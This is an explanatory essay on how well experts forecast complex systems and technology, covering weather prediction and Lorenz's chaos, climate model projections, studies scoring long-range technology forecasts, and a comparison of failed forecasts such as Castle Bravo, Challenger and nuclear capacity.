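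The past cases also involved machines that took over only part of what people could do, so they don't show what would happen if AI could do all of it. The more of a job a machine takes over, the more demand must grow to keep the same number of people employed. If the machine takes over 36% of the work, demand must grow by 56%. If it takes over 90%, demand must grow tenfold, and at 99% a hundredfold. Growth on that scale is rare, although American weaving came close over a century. New kinds of work could employ displaced workers, as they did after the telephone exchanges closed, but only if people could do that work better or more cheaply than AI. Christoph Herpfer, an economist at the University of Virginia, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that the lesson of radiology is that most jobs are probably safe for now, except in the "extreme scenario" of artificial general intelligence (AGI), in which AI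 could do all the tasks in a job.

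## Weather: a complex system that is forecast well

The atmosphere is as complex as an economy or a power grid. Sunlight, sea, wind and cloud all affect one another, and a small disturbance can grow into a storm. Yet meteorologists forecast the weather well and keep improving. ThatsMaths' *Weather Forecasts get Better and Better* (2020) reports that around 1970 a forecast for more than a day ahead was of doubtful use, but by 2020 forecasts were generally reliable for about a week. Complexity alone therefore cannot explain why experts in other fields went wrong.

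### How a computer forecasts the weather

Modern forecasts come from numerical weather prediction, which treats tomorrow's weather as something to calculate from today's. It has four steps:

1. Weather stations, satellites and other instruments measure the present state of the atmosphere.
2. A computer divides the atmosphere into a grid and uses the laws of physics to work out how fast the wind, pressure, density and temperature are changing at each point.
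3. It uses those rates to calculate the state a few minutes later, then repeats the calculation from the new state until it reaches the day of the forecast.
4. As new measurements arrive, the computer compares them with its forecast and corrects the starting state for the next one.

For instance, if the air at one point is 10°C and cooling by 0.6 degrees an hour, it will be 9.9°C ten minutes later. By then the wind and pressure have changed too, so the computer has to calculate a new rate of cooling. *The quiet revolution of numerical weather prediction* (Bauer, Thorpe and Brunet, 2015) describes a model at the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts that did this for two million columns of air, in 1,440 steps of ten minutes, to forecast ten days ahead. Many clouds are too small for such a model to represent individually, so modellers use approximate rules for their average effect.

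The fourth step has to allow for errors in both the forecast and the measurements. Suppose the last forecast gives 10°C for some place, with a typical error of 1 degree, and a thermometer there reads 12°C, with a typical error of half a degree. Averaging the two, with each weighted by the inverse square of its typical error, gives 11.6°C, which is closer to the thermometer reading because that is the more accurate figure. Forecasting centres solve a far larger version of this problem for the whole globe, using about ten million observations a day.

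Cleveland Abbe and Vilhelm Bjerknes proposed forecasting the weather from physical laws in the early 1900s, when there were few regular measurements and no computers. Meteorologists in Stockholm made the first real-time computer forecasts in 1954, with simplified equations. Computers powerful enough for the full equations arrived only in the 1970s.

### Lorenz and the growth of small errors

Around 1960 most meteorologists still forecast with statistical formulas that calculated tomorrow's weather as a weighted sum of features of today's. Edward Lorenz, a meteorologist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, built a simple physical model with 12 variables to compare with these formulas. In an account reprinted in *Chaos at Fifty* (Motter and Campbell, 2013), he describes restarting a simulation from numbers the computer had printed earlier. When he came back from coffee an hour later,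 the computer had simulated about two months of weather that looked nothing like the first run.

He suspected a faulty vacuum tube, but the cause was rounding. The computer stored more digits than it printed. The American Physical Society gives the example of 0.506127 printed as 0.506, though a profile in Dartmouth Alumni Magazine gives different digits. The difference between the two runs doubled about every four simulated days. At that rate, an error doubles about fifteen times in two simulated months and grows more than 30,000-fold.

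Lorenz (1963) used a simple rule to explain this effect in *Deterministic Nonperiodic Flow*. The rule doubles a number between 0 and 1, then subtracts the result from 2 if the original number was above one half. The table applies the rule repeatedly to the two numbers in the APS example.

| Step | Starting from 0.506127 | Starting from 0.506 | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5061 | 0.5060 | 0.0001 |
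| 4 | 0.098 | 0.096 | 0.002 |
| 8 | 0.431 | 0.464 | 0.033 |
| 10 | 0.274 | 0.144 | 0.130 |
| 12 | 0.904 | 0.576 | 0.328 |
| 13 | 0.192 | 0.848 | 0.656 |

For the first few steps, either sequence is a good forecast of the other. By step 13, one is near the bottom of the range and the other is near the top. The same starting number always gives the same sequence, with no randomness, but a forecaster who knows that number to only three decimal places cannot predict where the sequence will be after 13 steps.

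If a forecast's error doubles at each step, halving the starting error through better measurement delays failure by only one step, and making that error a thousand times smaller delays it by about ten. Better measurement helps even less in the real atmosphere, because errors in small features grow quickly and then spread to larger ones.

Lorenz concluded that no method could forecast the sufficiently distant future unless the present was known exactly. Like Rutherford on atomic power, he was predicting that something could not be done, but Lorenz's argument did not depend on the tools of his day. He did not claim to know how far ahead the limit lay, writing that "conceivably it could be a few days or a few centuries". Bauer and colleagues now put the limit at hours to days for small-scale events, one to two weeks for dangerous weather, and about a month for large weather patterns.

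### Turning many forecasts into a probability

Since forecasters can't know the starting state exactly, they run the model many times from slightly different starting states, all consistent with the measurements. This set of runs is called an ensemble. In 2015, the European Centre's ensemble had 50 runs, on a coarser grid than its main forecast. If 35 of the 50 runs show rain in a town on Thursday, the forecaster can start from a 70% probability of rain.

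Errors grow faster in some weather than in others, so a fixed margin of error would be too wide on some days and too narrow on others. With an ensemble, forecasters can treat Thursday's forecast as fairly safe if all 50 runs agree, but not if they scatter. The probabilities will understate the uncertainty if the starting states are too alike or if every run shares the same fault, so centres vary the model's physics as well as its starting state. But a mechanism missing from the model would still be missing from all 50 runs, as the lithium-7 reaction was from the calculations for Castle Bravo.

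Weather forecasters can check whether their probabilities are right because they issue so many of them. The US National Weather Service began issuing rain probabilities to the public nationwide in 1965, and *Probability forecasting in meteorology* calls the field unique for the very large sets of closely evaluated forecasts that resulted. If a forecaster gives ten days a 30% chance of rain, anything from one to five wet days would be unremarkable. If she gives 1,000 days a 30% chance, a count outside about 270 to 330 would suggest her probabilities are wrong.

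Murphy and Winkler (1977), in *Reliability of Subjective Probability Forecasts of Precipitation and Temperature*, reviewed American programmes in which forecasters used their own judgement to give probabilities. They concluded that forecasters could do this "in a reliable manner", meaning that the probabilities were well calibrated. The forecasts in Brier's 1950 sample were much less well calibrated, but that sample was small, so it is a weak baseline. The later result still shows that people can learn to give well-calibrated probabilities for a complex system.

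### A day of useful forecast per decade

Bauer and colleagues report that forecasts for three to ten days ahead have improved by about one day per decade, so a six-day forecast in 2015 was as accurate as a five-day forecast in 2005. ThatsMaths reports the same rate over a longer period, with one-week forecasts in 2020 about as good as three-day forecasts in 1980. In 2012, forecasters predicted Hurricane Sandy's unusual path eight days ahead.

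Weather centres usually score their forecasts on the height at which air pressure falls to about half its sea-level value. The score is the correlation between the forecast and actual departures from the normal height for each place, and anything above 60% counts as useful. This height, about five kilometres up, is a proxy for the rain and wind people care about, so centres also score rainfall separately.

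Computing power has grown about tenfold every five years since the 1980s, so each extra day of forecast range has come with roughly a hundredfold increase in computing, along with better science and more satellites. If errors grow exponentially, extending the range at a steady rate requires exponentially growing effort.

### Weather and climate

Forecasting climate is a different problem from forecasting weather, because climate scientists predict averages over decades. Nobody can say whether it will rain in Paris on a particular day next July, but July will almost certainly be warmer than January. Lorenz remarked that the statistics of an irregular flow are often regular. Over decades, the Earth's average temperature depends mainly on how much energy the planet gains and loses, and chaos in the daily weather largely averages out.

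Hausfather, Drake and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating the Performance of Past Climate Model Projections*, compared 17 projections published between 1970 and 2001 with the warming that followed, up to 2017. Ten were consistent with that warming, four were too high and three were too low. The researchers looked for every paper from before the early 1990s that had the necessary figures, which makes this a fairer sample than a list of famous successes or failures.

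A projection can fail because the model has the physics wrong, or because people emit more or less than the modeller assumed. To separate the two, Hausfather and colleagues divided the warming (ΔT) by the change in forcing (ΔF), which is the extra energy that greenhouse gases and other human influences trap, in watts per square metre. They then multiplied by 3.7, the forcing from a doubling of carbon dioxide:

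implied warming for doubled carbon dioxide = 3.7 × ΔT/ΔF

Suppose a modeller projected 0.6 degrees of warming from 1.2 watts of extra forcing, but forcing rose by only 0.8 watts and the world warmed by 0.4 degrees. The projected warming was 50% too high, but the formula gives 1.85 degrees in both cases, so the modeller was right about how much warming a given forcing produces. By this test, 14 of the 17 projections were consistent with observations.

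The best-known projection in the set, the middle scenario that NASA scientist James Hansen and his colleagues published in 1988, overestimated warming by about 54%. Its forcing grew 27% faster than actual forcing, mostly because the scenario had too much methane and too many halocarbons, a group of industrial gases. Adjusting for this reduces the overestimate to about 21% (1.54/1.27 ≈ 1.21), which is within the uncertainty of the comparison.

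Energy modellers also defend their solar figures as conditional projections, but climate modellers have a stronger case because researchers have compared the assumed conditions with what happened and corrected for the difference. The weakest part of the old climate projections was the forecast of human behaviour. Most overestimated future carbon dioxide, and some had concentrations rising twice as fast as they actually did.

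The 14 out of 17 still somewhat overstates the models' accuracy. A projection counts as consistent if the uncertainty range for its difference from observations includes zero, and three of the 17 came from a single model, Hansen's from 1988. Several models from the 1970s also gave the right warming partly by luck, because two errors roughly cancelled. They left out the time the oceans take to absorb heat, which made them too sensitive, and every influence except carbon dioxide, which made their forcing too low.

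### The conditions that made it work

Meteorologists began with known equations, which most forecasters of technology or the economy don't have. But forecasting may not always require solving them. Lorenz noted in 1963 that someone who knew nothing of his model's equations could still build a forecasting scheme from its past output. In February 2025 the European Centre began running AIFS, a machine-learned model trained on decades of past weather, alongside its physical model. The centre reported that AIFS did better on many measures, including the tracks of tropical cyclones. But physical models had helped reconstruct its training data, and it still needed an accurate estimate of the current weather to start from.

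Dense measurement improves weather forecasts. Forecasts for the Southern Hemisphere, which has far more ocean and fewer weather stations, used to be clearly worse than those for the Northern Hemisphere. Bauer and colleagues show that the gap closed after 1999, as centres learned to make better use of satellite data. The laws of physics are the same in both hemispheres, so the gap must have closed largely because forecasters knew the starting state of the atmosphere better.

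Forecasters also score their work every day, which lets them find the causes of particular errors. After a poor six-day forecast for Europe in February 2014, researchers traced the error to the tropical eastern Pacific, where there were few wind measurements. When they reran the forecast with that region kept close to its actual state, the error over Europe fell by about half. A forecaster who predicts rain daily gets 365 results a year, whereas the cancer specialists who received feedback training got five.

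Finally, a weather forecast does not affect the weather. A hurricane follows the same path whether or not anyone predicts it. This is less true of climate projections, because a warning may lead governments to cut emissions.

Weather alone can't show which of these conditions are essential, but each of the failed cases lacked at least one:

- Physicists in the 1930s lacked measurements of how neutrons behave in uranium.
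- The designers of Castle Bravo left a reaction out of their equations and had only one earlier American test of that size to check them against.
- NASA had few shuttle flights to learn from before Challenger's last launch and kept too little data to correct its estimates.
- Cardiologists scored anti-arrhythmic drugs by extra heartbeats and, until CAST, had no large trial that scored them by deaths.
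- Forecasters of nuclear and solar power had no equations for the choices of utilities, governments and manufacturers, who changed their plans as costs and policies changed.
- Those who predicted mass unemployment, or the end of radiology, were forecasting the behaviour of employers, customers and students, who could all react to the technology and to the forecast itself.

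## How often long-range technology forecasts come true

Several researchers have scored whole collections of long-range forecasts instead of picking out famous failures. They reported accuracy rates from about 35% to 76%.

### A hundred predictions for the year 2000

In 1967 Herman Kahn, a nuclear strategist turned futurist, and Anthony Wiener published *The Year 2000*, which listed 100 technical innovations they considered very likely by the end of the century. Albright (2002) checked the list in *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*. According to Muehlhauser (2017), eight experts independently rated each prediction on a five-point scale. The best-rated predictions included widespread business use of computers and satellite broadcasts direct to homes. Human hibernation and mining with nuclear explosives were among the worst-rated.

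About 45% of the predictions were correct. In computing and communications the figure was about 80%, while in every other field it was less than about half. Albright's explanation is that by 1967 computing and communications technologies were already getting steadily better and cheaper, so a forecaster could do well by assuming that this would continue. Growth alone was not enough to make such an assumption safe. Nuclear capacity was also growing fast when the IAEA made its forecasts in the 1970s, but American plants were becoming more expensive.

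Kahn and Wiener were also much too confident. They wrote that they would probably agree with 90–95% of the estimates on their list. This could mean that they expected 90 to 95 of the innovations to arrive, or only that they thought nearly all of them had a good chance. Muehlhauser prefers the first reading because the book also lists 25 "less likely" innovations, which Kahn and Wiener called even-money bets, give or take a factor of five, or about 17% to 83%. They must therefore have considered everything on the main list more than 83% likely. If they had given each item on it 90%, their Brier score would have been 0.45, far worse than the 0.25 they would have got by giving each item 50%.

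### Comparing predicted dates with actual ones

In *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts*, Fye and colleagues (2013) checked whether and when the events predicted in about 300 forecasts happened. Forecasters overestimated the wait about as often as they underestimated it. Short-term forecasts were more accurate than long-term ones, and quantitative methods were more accurate than qualitative ones. Forecasts about computers and robots were more accurate than the rest, but the researchers could not explain why from their data. Events that experts predicted were the most likely to happen eventually. The researchers concluded that experts are best at predicting whether something will happen, and that quantitative methods are best for predicting when.

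The consulting firm behind that study later applied its method to forecasts of ten years or more, on subjects from population to energy. *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts* (Mullins, 2018) covers 769 forecasts from 16 reports published between 1964 and 2000. The firm's analysts could determine the outcomes of 435. They counted a forecast as successful if its timing was off by no more than 30% of the forecast's length, so a forecast made in 1990 for 2000 succeeded if the event came between 1997 and 2003. Of the 435 forecasts, 152 (35%) succeeded.

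The table shows the five methods with enough forecasts to compare and excludes 12 forecasts with extreme errors. The last column is calculated from Mullins's counts.

| Method | Forecasts | Event happened roughly on time | Event happened at any time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantitative trend analysis | 78 | 49% | 67% |
| Qualitative trend analysis | 36 | 42% | 69% |
| Models | 107 | 38% | 59% |
| Scenarios and games | 128 | 31% | 50% |
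| Asking experts | 58 | 17% | 33% |

Here the events that experts predicted were the least likely to happen at all, the opposite of what Fye and colleagues found. But nearly all of these expert forecasts came from a single 1964 report by RAND, an American research institute. Analysts who extend trends tend to choose subjects with good historical records, such as the growth of cities, so the gap may reflect the subjects more than the methods.

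Mullins concludes that every method beats an uninformed guess, but the figures do not support this for experts. She calculates that a random guess would succeed 21% of the time, which is more often than the experts did. She tested whether each method was worse than guessing and, when she found no evidence that it was, treated it as better. The experts' 58 forecasts are too few to show whether experts are better or worse than guessing.

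She also found that forecasts for more than 20 years ahead succeeded about as often (36%) as ten-year forecasts (34%). The longer forecasts had an easier test, however, because the permitted error grows with the length of the forecast. The permitted window is six years wide for a ten-year forecast and 18 years wide for a 30-year forecast.

Like Fye and colleagues, Mullins found that forecasters missed dates about equally in both directions. She could calculate an error only for the 236 forecasts, out of 423, whose events had happened. Some of the other 187 probably failed because the forecaster expected an invention far too soon, and leaving those out makes forecasters look less optimistic than they were.

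Kott and Perconti (2018) reported a much higher average accuracy, 0.76, for forecasts of military technology 20 to 30 years ahead. Forecasts of information technologies were again more accurate than those of physical ones.

### Why the percentages cannot be compared

Muehlhauser reviewed such studies in 2019 for Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker that had funded Mullins's work. He found it hard to learn much from them and advised against drawing major conclusions from Mullins's results.

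One reason is that nobody knows how hard the forecasts were. Suppose, to use invented figures, that two equally skilled forecasters each get 95% of easy questions and 25% of hard ones right. If four-fifths of the first forecaster's questions are easy and four-fifths of the second's are hard, the first will score 81% and the second 39%. Difficulty alone would then produce a gap as large as the one between Kott and Perconti's figure and Mullins's. A baseline would help, such as a poll of educated people taken at the time or a simple extension of the trend, but these studies rarely have one. Mullins used a random guess as a baseline, which Muehlhauser did not find convincing.

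When a forecast is vague, judges have to decide what it means before they can score it. In 1964 forecasters predicted that "reliable weather forecasts" would be in use between 1972 and 1988. Weather forecasts improved throughout that period, so whether the prediction came true depends on how accurate a forecast must be to count as reliable. Some precise forecasts are nearly as hard to check, because nobody kept the right statistics. The analysts in Mullins's study looked for the number of cities with over a million people in 2000 and found two sources, but neither had a figure for that year.

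Scoring rules can also count accurate forecasts as failures. Mullins treated every forecast as a claim about when something would first happen. Another 1964 forecast was that soldiers would have a light rocket weapon by 1984. It was pointless, because the bazooka had existed since 1942, but it was hardly wrong. Mullins's list of failures includes a forecast with the same two dates, recorded as 42 years out.

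Few of the forecasters gave probabilities, so their calibration is unknown. Mullins counted any forecast with a stated chance of 60% or more as a prediction that the event would happen. If a forecaster gave ten events a 60% chance and six happened, she would be perfectly calibrated, but this rule would count four of her forecasts as failures.

Finally, researchers can score only the forecasts that somebody kept, and they tend to choose well-known ones. Open Philanthropy picked the reports for Mullins's study partly for their analytical rigour, which may have raised the success rate. Choosing well-known forecasts could lower the rate, if people remember the boldest predictions best. Most forecasters also had little reason to be careful, because nobody planned to check their work.

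### Tetlock's studies of political experts

Philip Tetlock avoided most of these problems by designing the questions himself. In the study behind his 2005 book *Expert Political Judgment*, he gave experts questions with a fixed set of answers and asked them how probable each answer was. One question was whether the share of a country's budget spent on defence would rise, fall or stay about the same. Someone choosing at random among three answers would be right a third of the time, so Tetlock could compare the experts with chance.

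People often cite Tetlock's study for the finding that expert accuracy declines towards chance about five years ahead. Tetlock later wrote that nobody has shown an ability to predict politics or economics ten years ahead, beyond "the excruciatingly obvious". In the Open Philanthropy review, Muehlhauser is more cautious, because the published scores declined less than he had expected from hearing the claim. When Tetlock wrote the book, only a few of the ten-year forecasts and none of the 25-year ones had come due, so his "long-term" results mostly describe forecasts for three to five years ahead.

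Tetlock's later Good Judgment Project, a forecasting tournament, mostly used questions that closed within six months. About a year before a question closed, ordinary participants did no better than chance at picking the more likely answer. Superforecasters, people with a proven record of accuracy in such tournaments, did substantially better and were about as accurate a year ahead as four months ahead. Their accuracy might therefore decline slowly over longer periods too, but the project did not test this.

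Hardly any of these questions were about technology, which could be easier or harder to predict than politics. The cost of computing fell for decades, whereas power changes hands so regularly in democracies that even the election after next is very hard to predict. But Tetlock chose questions for which a forecaster could find a base rate, and a new invention may not have one.

### The dispute over futurists

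In *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine* (2022), Karnofsky, then co-head of Open Philanthropy, tested the argument that forecasts about advanced AI deserve little attention because futurists have always been bad at predicting the distant future. He asked the research group Arb to score predictions by Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein. All three were famous for their science fiction, not for being right about the future, and Arb used only their non-fiction. The predictions were for at least 30 years ahead, although most had no date and Arb had to assume one.

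| Author | Right | Wrong | Ambiguous or near miss | Share right, leaving out unclear cases | Share right of all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asimov | 23 | 29 | 14 | 44% | 35% |
| Clarke | 129 | 148 | 48 | 47% | 40% |
| Heinlein | 19 | 41 | 7 | 32% | 28% |

Karnofsky found Asimov impressive, Clarke solid and Heinlein poor, and called their record as a whole "fine". In 1964, for example, Asimov correctly predicted that only unmanned craft would have landed on Mars by 2014, but he also expected ground vehicles to travel a foot or two above the road. Karnofsky admits that he has no clear standard for "fine" and relies on how difficult the predictions look to him.

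Arb also rated the difficulty of the predictions, but those ratings are doubtful. Asimov and Clarke were right slightly more often on the difficult predictions than on their predictions overall, which is odd if the ratings measure difficulty. Arb described its highest level as "prescient", which fits only a prediction that came true. The scorers may have rated some predictions as harder because they knew those predictions had come true.

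Other people rate futurists' accuracy much lower. One critic went through Wikipedia's list of well-known futurists, and none of those he could properly score got more than about 10% right. He gave the inventor Ray Kurzweil 7%, using a list that a business partner of Kurzweil's had cited as proof of 86% accuracy. Karnofsky rates Kurzweil between "mediocre" and "fine", based on two earlier assessments of predictions Kurzweil made in 1999. In these assessments, the predictions for 2009 were true or weakly true about as often as they were false or weakly false, but for 2019, the false ones outnumbered the true ones by almost three to one.

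Karnofsky and the critic scored mostly different people and used different rules. Karnofsky leaves near misses out of the calculation, while the critic counts them as wrong. The critic also discards any statement that something "may" happen, because no outcome could prove it false. Counting every unclear case as wrong, as in the last column of the table, lowers Asimov's score by nine points but leaves it far above 10%. The rest of the gap must come from the choice of people and from stricter readings of individual predictions.

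Those readings can differ a good deal. Heinlein wrote in 1949 that space travel would come "not fifty years from now, but much sooner", and Arb marked this wrong. A reader of Karnofsky's post objected, with some justification, since astronauts walked on the Moon 20 years later. In *Automating Arb's Big Three Report*, Spicer had an AI language model score some of Asimov's predictions on Arb's scale. Its scores matched Arb's for seven out of ten and were generally harsher, even after Spicer adjusted his instructions to bring them closer to Arb's.

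The two men also want to know different things. The critic is looking for methods that people can rely on, so a method that usually fails is no use to him. Karnofsky only needs to show that thoughtful people can make surprising predictions with a reasonable chance of being right. He accepts that past futurists were overconfident, but treats this as a separate fault. He has a point, since a prediction with a 40% chance of coming true can be worth preparing for. But someone deciding how much to spend on preparing needs to know whether the chance is 40% or 90%, and readers could not have learned that from Kahn and Wiener's book.

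### Which kinds of forecast did better

Karnofsky's figures can also be split into predictions about what technology could do and predictions about how it would interact with the economy or culture. Excluding unclear cases, the three writers were right in 51% of their predictions about capabilities and 35% of the others. Each writer did better on capabilities, and the gap was widest for Asimov, at 73% against 32%. This fits the history of automation, in which forecasters often predicted the machines correctly but misjudged their effect on jobs.

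*Futurism's Track Record* draws a similar contrast, based on one author's impressions from reading many old predictions. The author thinks futurists have been fairly accurate about what would become feasible, often too optimistic about when, and poor at predicting long-term social consequences. The evidence on timing is less clear, because the studies that found no bias towards optimism counted errors only for predicted events that happened.

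In Mullins's study, 41% of population forecasts and 37% of technology forecasts succeeded, but only 18% of economic forecasts did. Population is easier to forecast than economic growth because most of the people who will be adults in 20 years are already alive. None of these results concern reliability, so they cannot show whether NASA's managers were unusual in underestimating how often their machines would fail.

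Forecasters did best most consistently in computing. Albright, Fye and colleagues, and Kott and Perconti all found that forecasts about computers or information technology did better than others. But their collections cover overlapping decades, in which computers kept becoming faster and cheaper, so their findings are closer to three observations of one long trend than to three separate successes. Still, a forecaster in 1967 who trusted that trend had to judge that it would last.

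## What the failed forecasts have in common and where they differ

The table compares the main failed forecasts. "Too much" and "too little" refer to what the forecaster expected of the technology. Castle Bravo's designers expected too little of their bomb, which made the planners too optimistic about safety.

| Forecast | Kind | Expected | Size of the error | Main cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atomic energy, 1933: no power from splitting atoms | Feasibility | Too little | A reactor ran nine years later | Missing mechanism (chain reaction) |
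| Castle Bravo, 1954: about 6 megatons | Effect | Too little | 15 megatons, 2.5 times the forecast | Missing mechanism (lithium-7) |
| Castle Bravo, 1954: fallout would miss inhabited islands | Effect | Too little | Fallout source about 100 miles wide, not 15 | Missing mechanism (debris from the top of the cloud) |
| Space Shuttle, before 1986: one loss in 100,000 flights | Reliability | Too much | Two losses in 135 flights, about 1,500 times the forecast rate | A number the institution needed |
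| Anti-arrhythmic drugs, 1980s: fewer deaths | Effect | Too much | 8.3% died on two of the drugs, 3.5% on placebo | Surrogate measure |
| Investigators' own clinical trials: 72% chance of finishing on time | Timing | Too much | 13% finished on time | Reference class ignored |
| COVID-19 vaccine, 2020: available to the public by September or October 2021 | Timing | Too little | Four or five months early | Money and parallel work |
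| World nuclear capacity, 1974: 3,600 GW in 2000 | Effect | Too much | 351 GW, about a tenth of the forecast | Utilities and customers changed course |
| Solar costs, 2010: falling 2.6% a year | Effect | Too little | Fell 15% a year | Untested limits on cost and growth |
| Automation, 1964: little need for human labour | Effect | Too much | American jobs roughly doubled by 2000 | People adapted |
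| Radiology, 2016: stop training radiologists | Timing and effect | Too much | The number of American radiologists grew | People adapted |

Most of these errors had several causes, so the last column involves some judgement.

### Errors in the reasoning

The atomic and Castle Bravo forecasts failed because they left out mechanisms. Missing mechanisms also contributed to the errors about anti-arrhythmic drugs, which could provoke dangerous rhythms, and about the space shuttle, where analysts greatly underestimated the danger from foam. But the forecasters of nuclear capacity had listed the main obstacles and underestimated them. Forecasters can't look up a mechanism they haven't thought of, but an unexplained result is a sign that one may exist. Castle Bravo's planners could not account for most of the debris from the earlier Mike test, and NASA could not explain why damage to the O-rings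 varied. Rutherford had no comparable warning, because his reasoning about proton beams was correct.

Cardiologists and those who judged radiology software by its benchmark scores relied on surrogate measures, whereas the physicists and energy modellers forecast megatons, gigawatts and prices directly. A trial that records the real outcome will expose a bad surrogate. CAST did so, but only after doctors had widely prescribed the drugs.

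Several forecasters used the wrong reference class or ignored a good one. Experts who expected a vaccine to take many years compared it with ordinary vaccines, while clinical investigators and NASA's managers set aside useful records. Rutherford is again an exception, because no earlier source of energy resembled a chain reaction. A forecaster can test a reference class by asking what caused the past results and whether those causes still apply. The National Academies' *Existing Technology Forecasting Methodologies* gives similar advice about trends, which may not continue when the forces behind them change. The causes of slow vaccine development changed in 2020, when governments paid to remove delays.

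The same chapter describes Green and Armstrong's procedure for choosing comparisons. At least five experts list as many past cases as they can without considering similarity, and only then rate how similar each one is to the case being forecast. An administrator turns the ratings into a forecast by a rule fixed in advance, such as adopting the outcome of the closest match. This makes it harder to pick a convenient comparison, but the experts must still know which similarities matter.

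### Pressure, money and adaptation

NASA's figure of 1 in 100,000 is the clearest example of a number shaped by what an institution needed. Clinical investigators may also have wanted to sound confident, and drug companies promoted the reasoning that misled cardiologists. There is no sign that such pressure distorted the forecast of Castle Bravo's yield, though the need to save money affected the decision not to evacuate the islanders. An estimate from someone with less at stake can reveal this kind of distortion, and NASA had one by 1983 in the Air Force contractor's study of the boosters.

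The pressure at NASA continued after Challenger. *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Dulac, Marais and Leveson, 2011) reports that before the Columbia accident, NASA gave all shuttle employees screensavers that counted down to a launch for the International Space Station. The countdown signaled to staff that the deadline mattered most, even though managers said otherwise.

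Money and effort sped up both the first reactor and the COVID-19 vaccines. Works in Progress' *Magical systems thinking* (2025) reports that the American vaccine programme, Operation Warp Speed, had $18 billion and backed six candidates based on three technologies. The money helped in 2020 because researchers already knew how to design a vaccine, whereas decades of spending on cancer have brought slower progress. Funding played no part in the errors about Castle Bravo or the heart drugs. A forecaster can allow for a change in funding by giving two dates, one for normal spending and one for an emergency.

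People's reactions upset the forecasts about jobs, radiology and nuclear power, but could not have changed how lithium-7 behaved. Works in Progress describes another example. In the 1950s, the engineer Jay Forrester helped a General Electric refrigerator factory that kept swinging between shortages and gluts. Retailers, distributors and the warehouse each passed on orders late, which turned small changes in demand into large swings in production. Forrester reduced the swings by basing production on longer-term sales.

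In 1970 the Club of Rome, a group concerned with global problems, asked Forrester to model the world economy. In most of his scenarios, living standards had begun an irreversible decline by 2025. Instead, world output is now about five times its 1970 level after inflation, and the death rate from air pollution almost halved between 1990 and 2021. Works in Progress argues that such models fail because people pursue their own plans, whereas the managers of the factory Forrester had studied could control every stage of their supply chain. This explanation is plausible, but one failed model cannot show that it is correct, and some of the decline Forrester projected lies after 2025.

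Forecasters can sometimes learn from earlier cases how people will react. When digital images made radiologists faster, doctors ordered many more scans, and this was known well before 2016. But in 1964, nobody could have listed the new jobs that would appear.

### Normal accidents and high-reliability organizations

The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that some technological systems, such as nuclear power stations, will have accidents that nobody can foresee or prevent, because they are both complex and tightly coupled. A system is complex in his sense if its parts can affect one another in ways that nobody planned or can easily see. It is tightly coupled if it has so little slack that trouble spreads before anyone can intervene. A university has only the first property, since a failing sociology department doesn't stop the physicists working, and an assembly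 line has only the second.

His main example was the accident at Three Mile Island. In Downer's retelling (*Anatomy of a Disaster*, 2010), moisture from a blocked filter shut off cooling water, the backup valves were closed, and a tag hid the light that would have shown they were closed. Another valve then failed while its indicator light showed that it had worked. Each fault was ordinary, and the chance of that exact combination was tiny. But if a system has a billion possible combinations of faults, each independent and with a one-in-a-billion chance, the chance that at least one occurs is about 63%.

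Few of the failed forecasts fit Perrow's theory. According to Psych Safety's *Normal Accidents*, his test is whether the designers had anticipated how the failures would interact. He did not count Challenger, which broke up because of damage to one joint, a problem engineers had already seen. Columbia comes closer, since designers never meant the foam to affect the wing, but Dulac and colleagues note that NASA had known about falling foam for two decades. Castle Bravo did not involve a series of small faults, and the forecasts about energy and jobs were not about accidents. Perrow's two properties also do not make a system unpredictable in general, since the atmosphere has both and meteorologists forecast it well for days ahead.

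Castle Bravo fits what Downer calls an "epistemic accident", in which engineers rely on a reasonable belief that turns out to be false. His example is a Boeing 737 that lost an 18-foot strip of its fuselage over Hawaii in 1988. Boeing had pressurized and depressurized a section of fuselage 150,000 times, twice its intended life, without major cracks. But the test section was new, well made and dry, while the aircraft that failed was 19 years old, badly bonded and corroded by salt water. Tiny cracks along a row of rivets joined up faster than anyone had thought possible. Like Castle Bravo's designers, Boeing had relied on a test that lacked the crucial cause of the failure.

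Downer expects these accidents mostly in novel designs. Unlike Perrow's accidents, they are likely to happen again until engineers find the false belief behind them, and engineers learn something new from them. But his claim that nobody could have prevented the 1988 accident is open to dispute, because the official investigation also blamed the airline's maintenance.

Perrow's critics reply that some organizations run dangerous systems with very few accidents. Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, studied air traffic control and aircraft carriers, among others, and called them high-reliability organizations. They attributed this success to four habits:

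- agreeing that safety matters as much as performance
- combining central control with local decisions
- learning from near misses
- keeping backups

Dulac and colleagues doubt that these cases refute Perrow. Air traffic controllers divide the sky into separate sectors and keep aircraft well apart, so they have time to correct mistakes. Carriers in peacetime can delay or divert aircraft. Both systems are therefore loosely coupled, and their safety supports Perrow's theory as much as it challenges it. The shuttle was at the other extreme, with more than 4,000 parts whose failure could destroy it, though some had backups. At any time, NASA had granted over 3,000 waivers for unresolved problems with these parts.

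But Dulac and colleagues also think Perrow was too pessimistic, because he considered only one remedy, adding backups, which makes a system more complex. Engineers can also simplify a design or limit the harm when it fails. A ship's designer can provide lifeboats without predicting every cause of sinking. Evacuating the islanders before Castle Bravo would have protected them whatever the yield or the wind.

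### Why "experts are overconfident" is not enough

Forecasters in the table expected too much in six cases and too little in five, so another general explanation, that experts expect too much, doesn't fit every case. These numbers can't be generalized to all experts, but they show the danger of always correcting forecasts in the same direction.

The forecasts erred in different directions, so a correction that improves one can make another worse. The clinical investigators' record might suggest doubling every estimate of how long something will take. But in mid-2020, vaccine experts expected the public to wait about 15 more months for a vaccine, and the actual wait was about 11. Doubling their estimate to 30 months would have increased the error from 4 months to 19. Similarly, halving the forecast of nuclear capacity would have improved it, but halving the projected fall in solar costs would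 have made that projection worse.

Overconfidence is a better explanation if it means giving too narrow a range. The ranges for Castle Bravo's yield and for nuclear capacity were both too narrow, and a wider range helps whether the forecast is too high or too low. But no standard margin would have covered every case, because Castle Bravo's yield was 2.5 times the forecast and the actual figure for the shuttle was about 1,500 times the forecast. Some experts, such as the weather forecasters and the oncologists who estimated survival times, were not overconfident.

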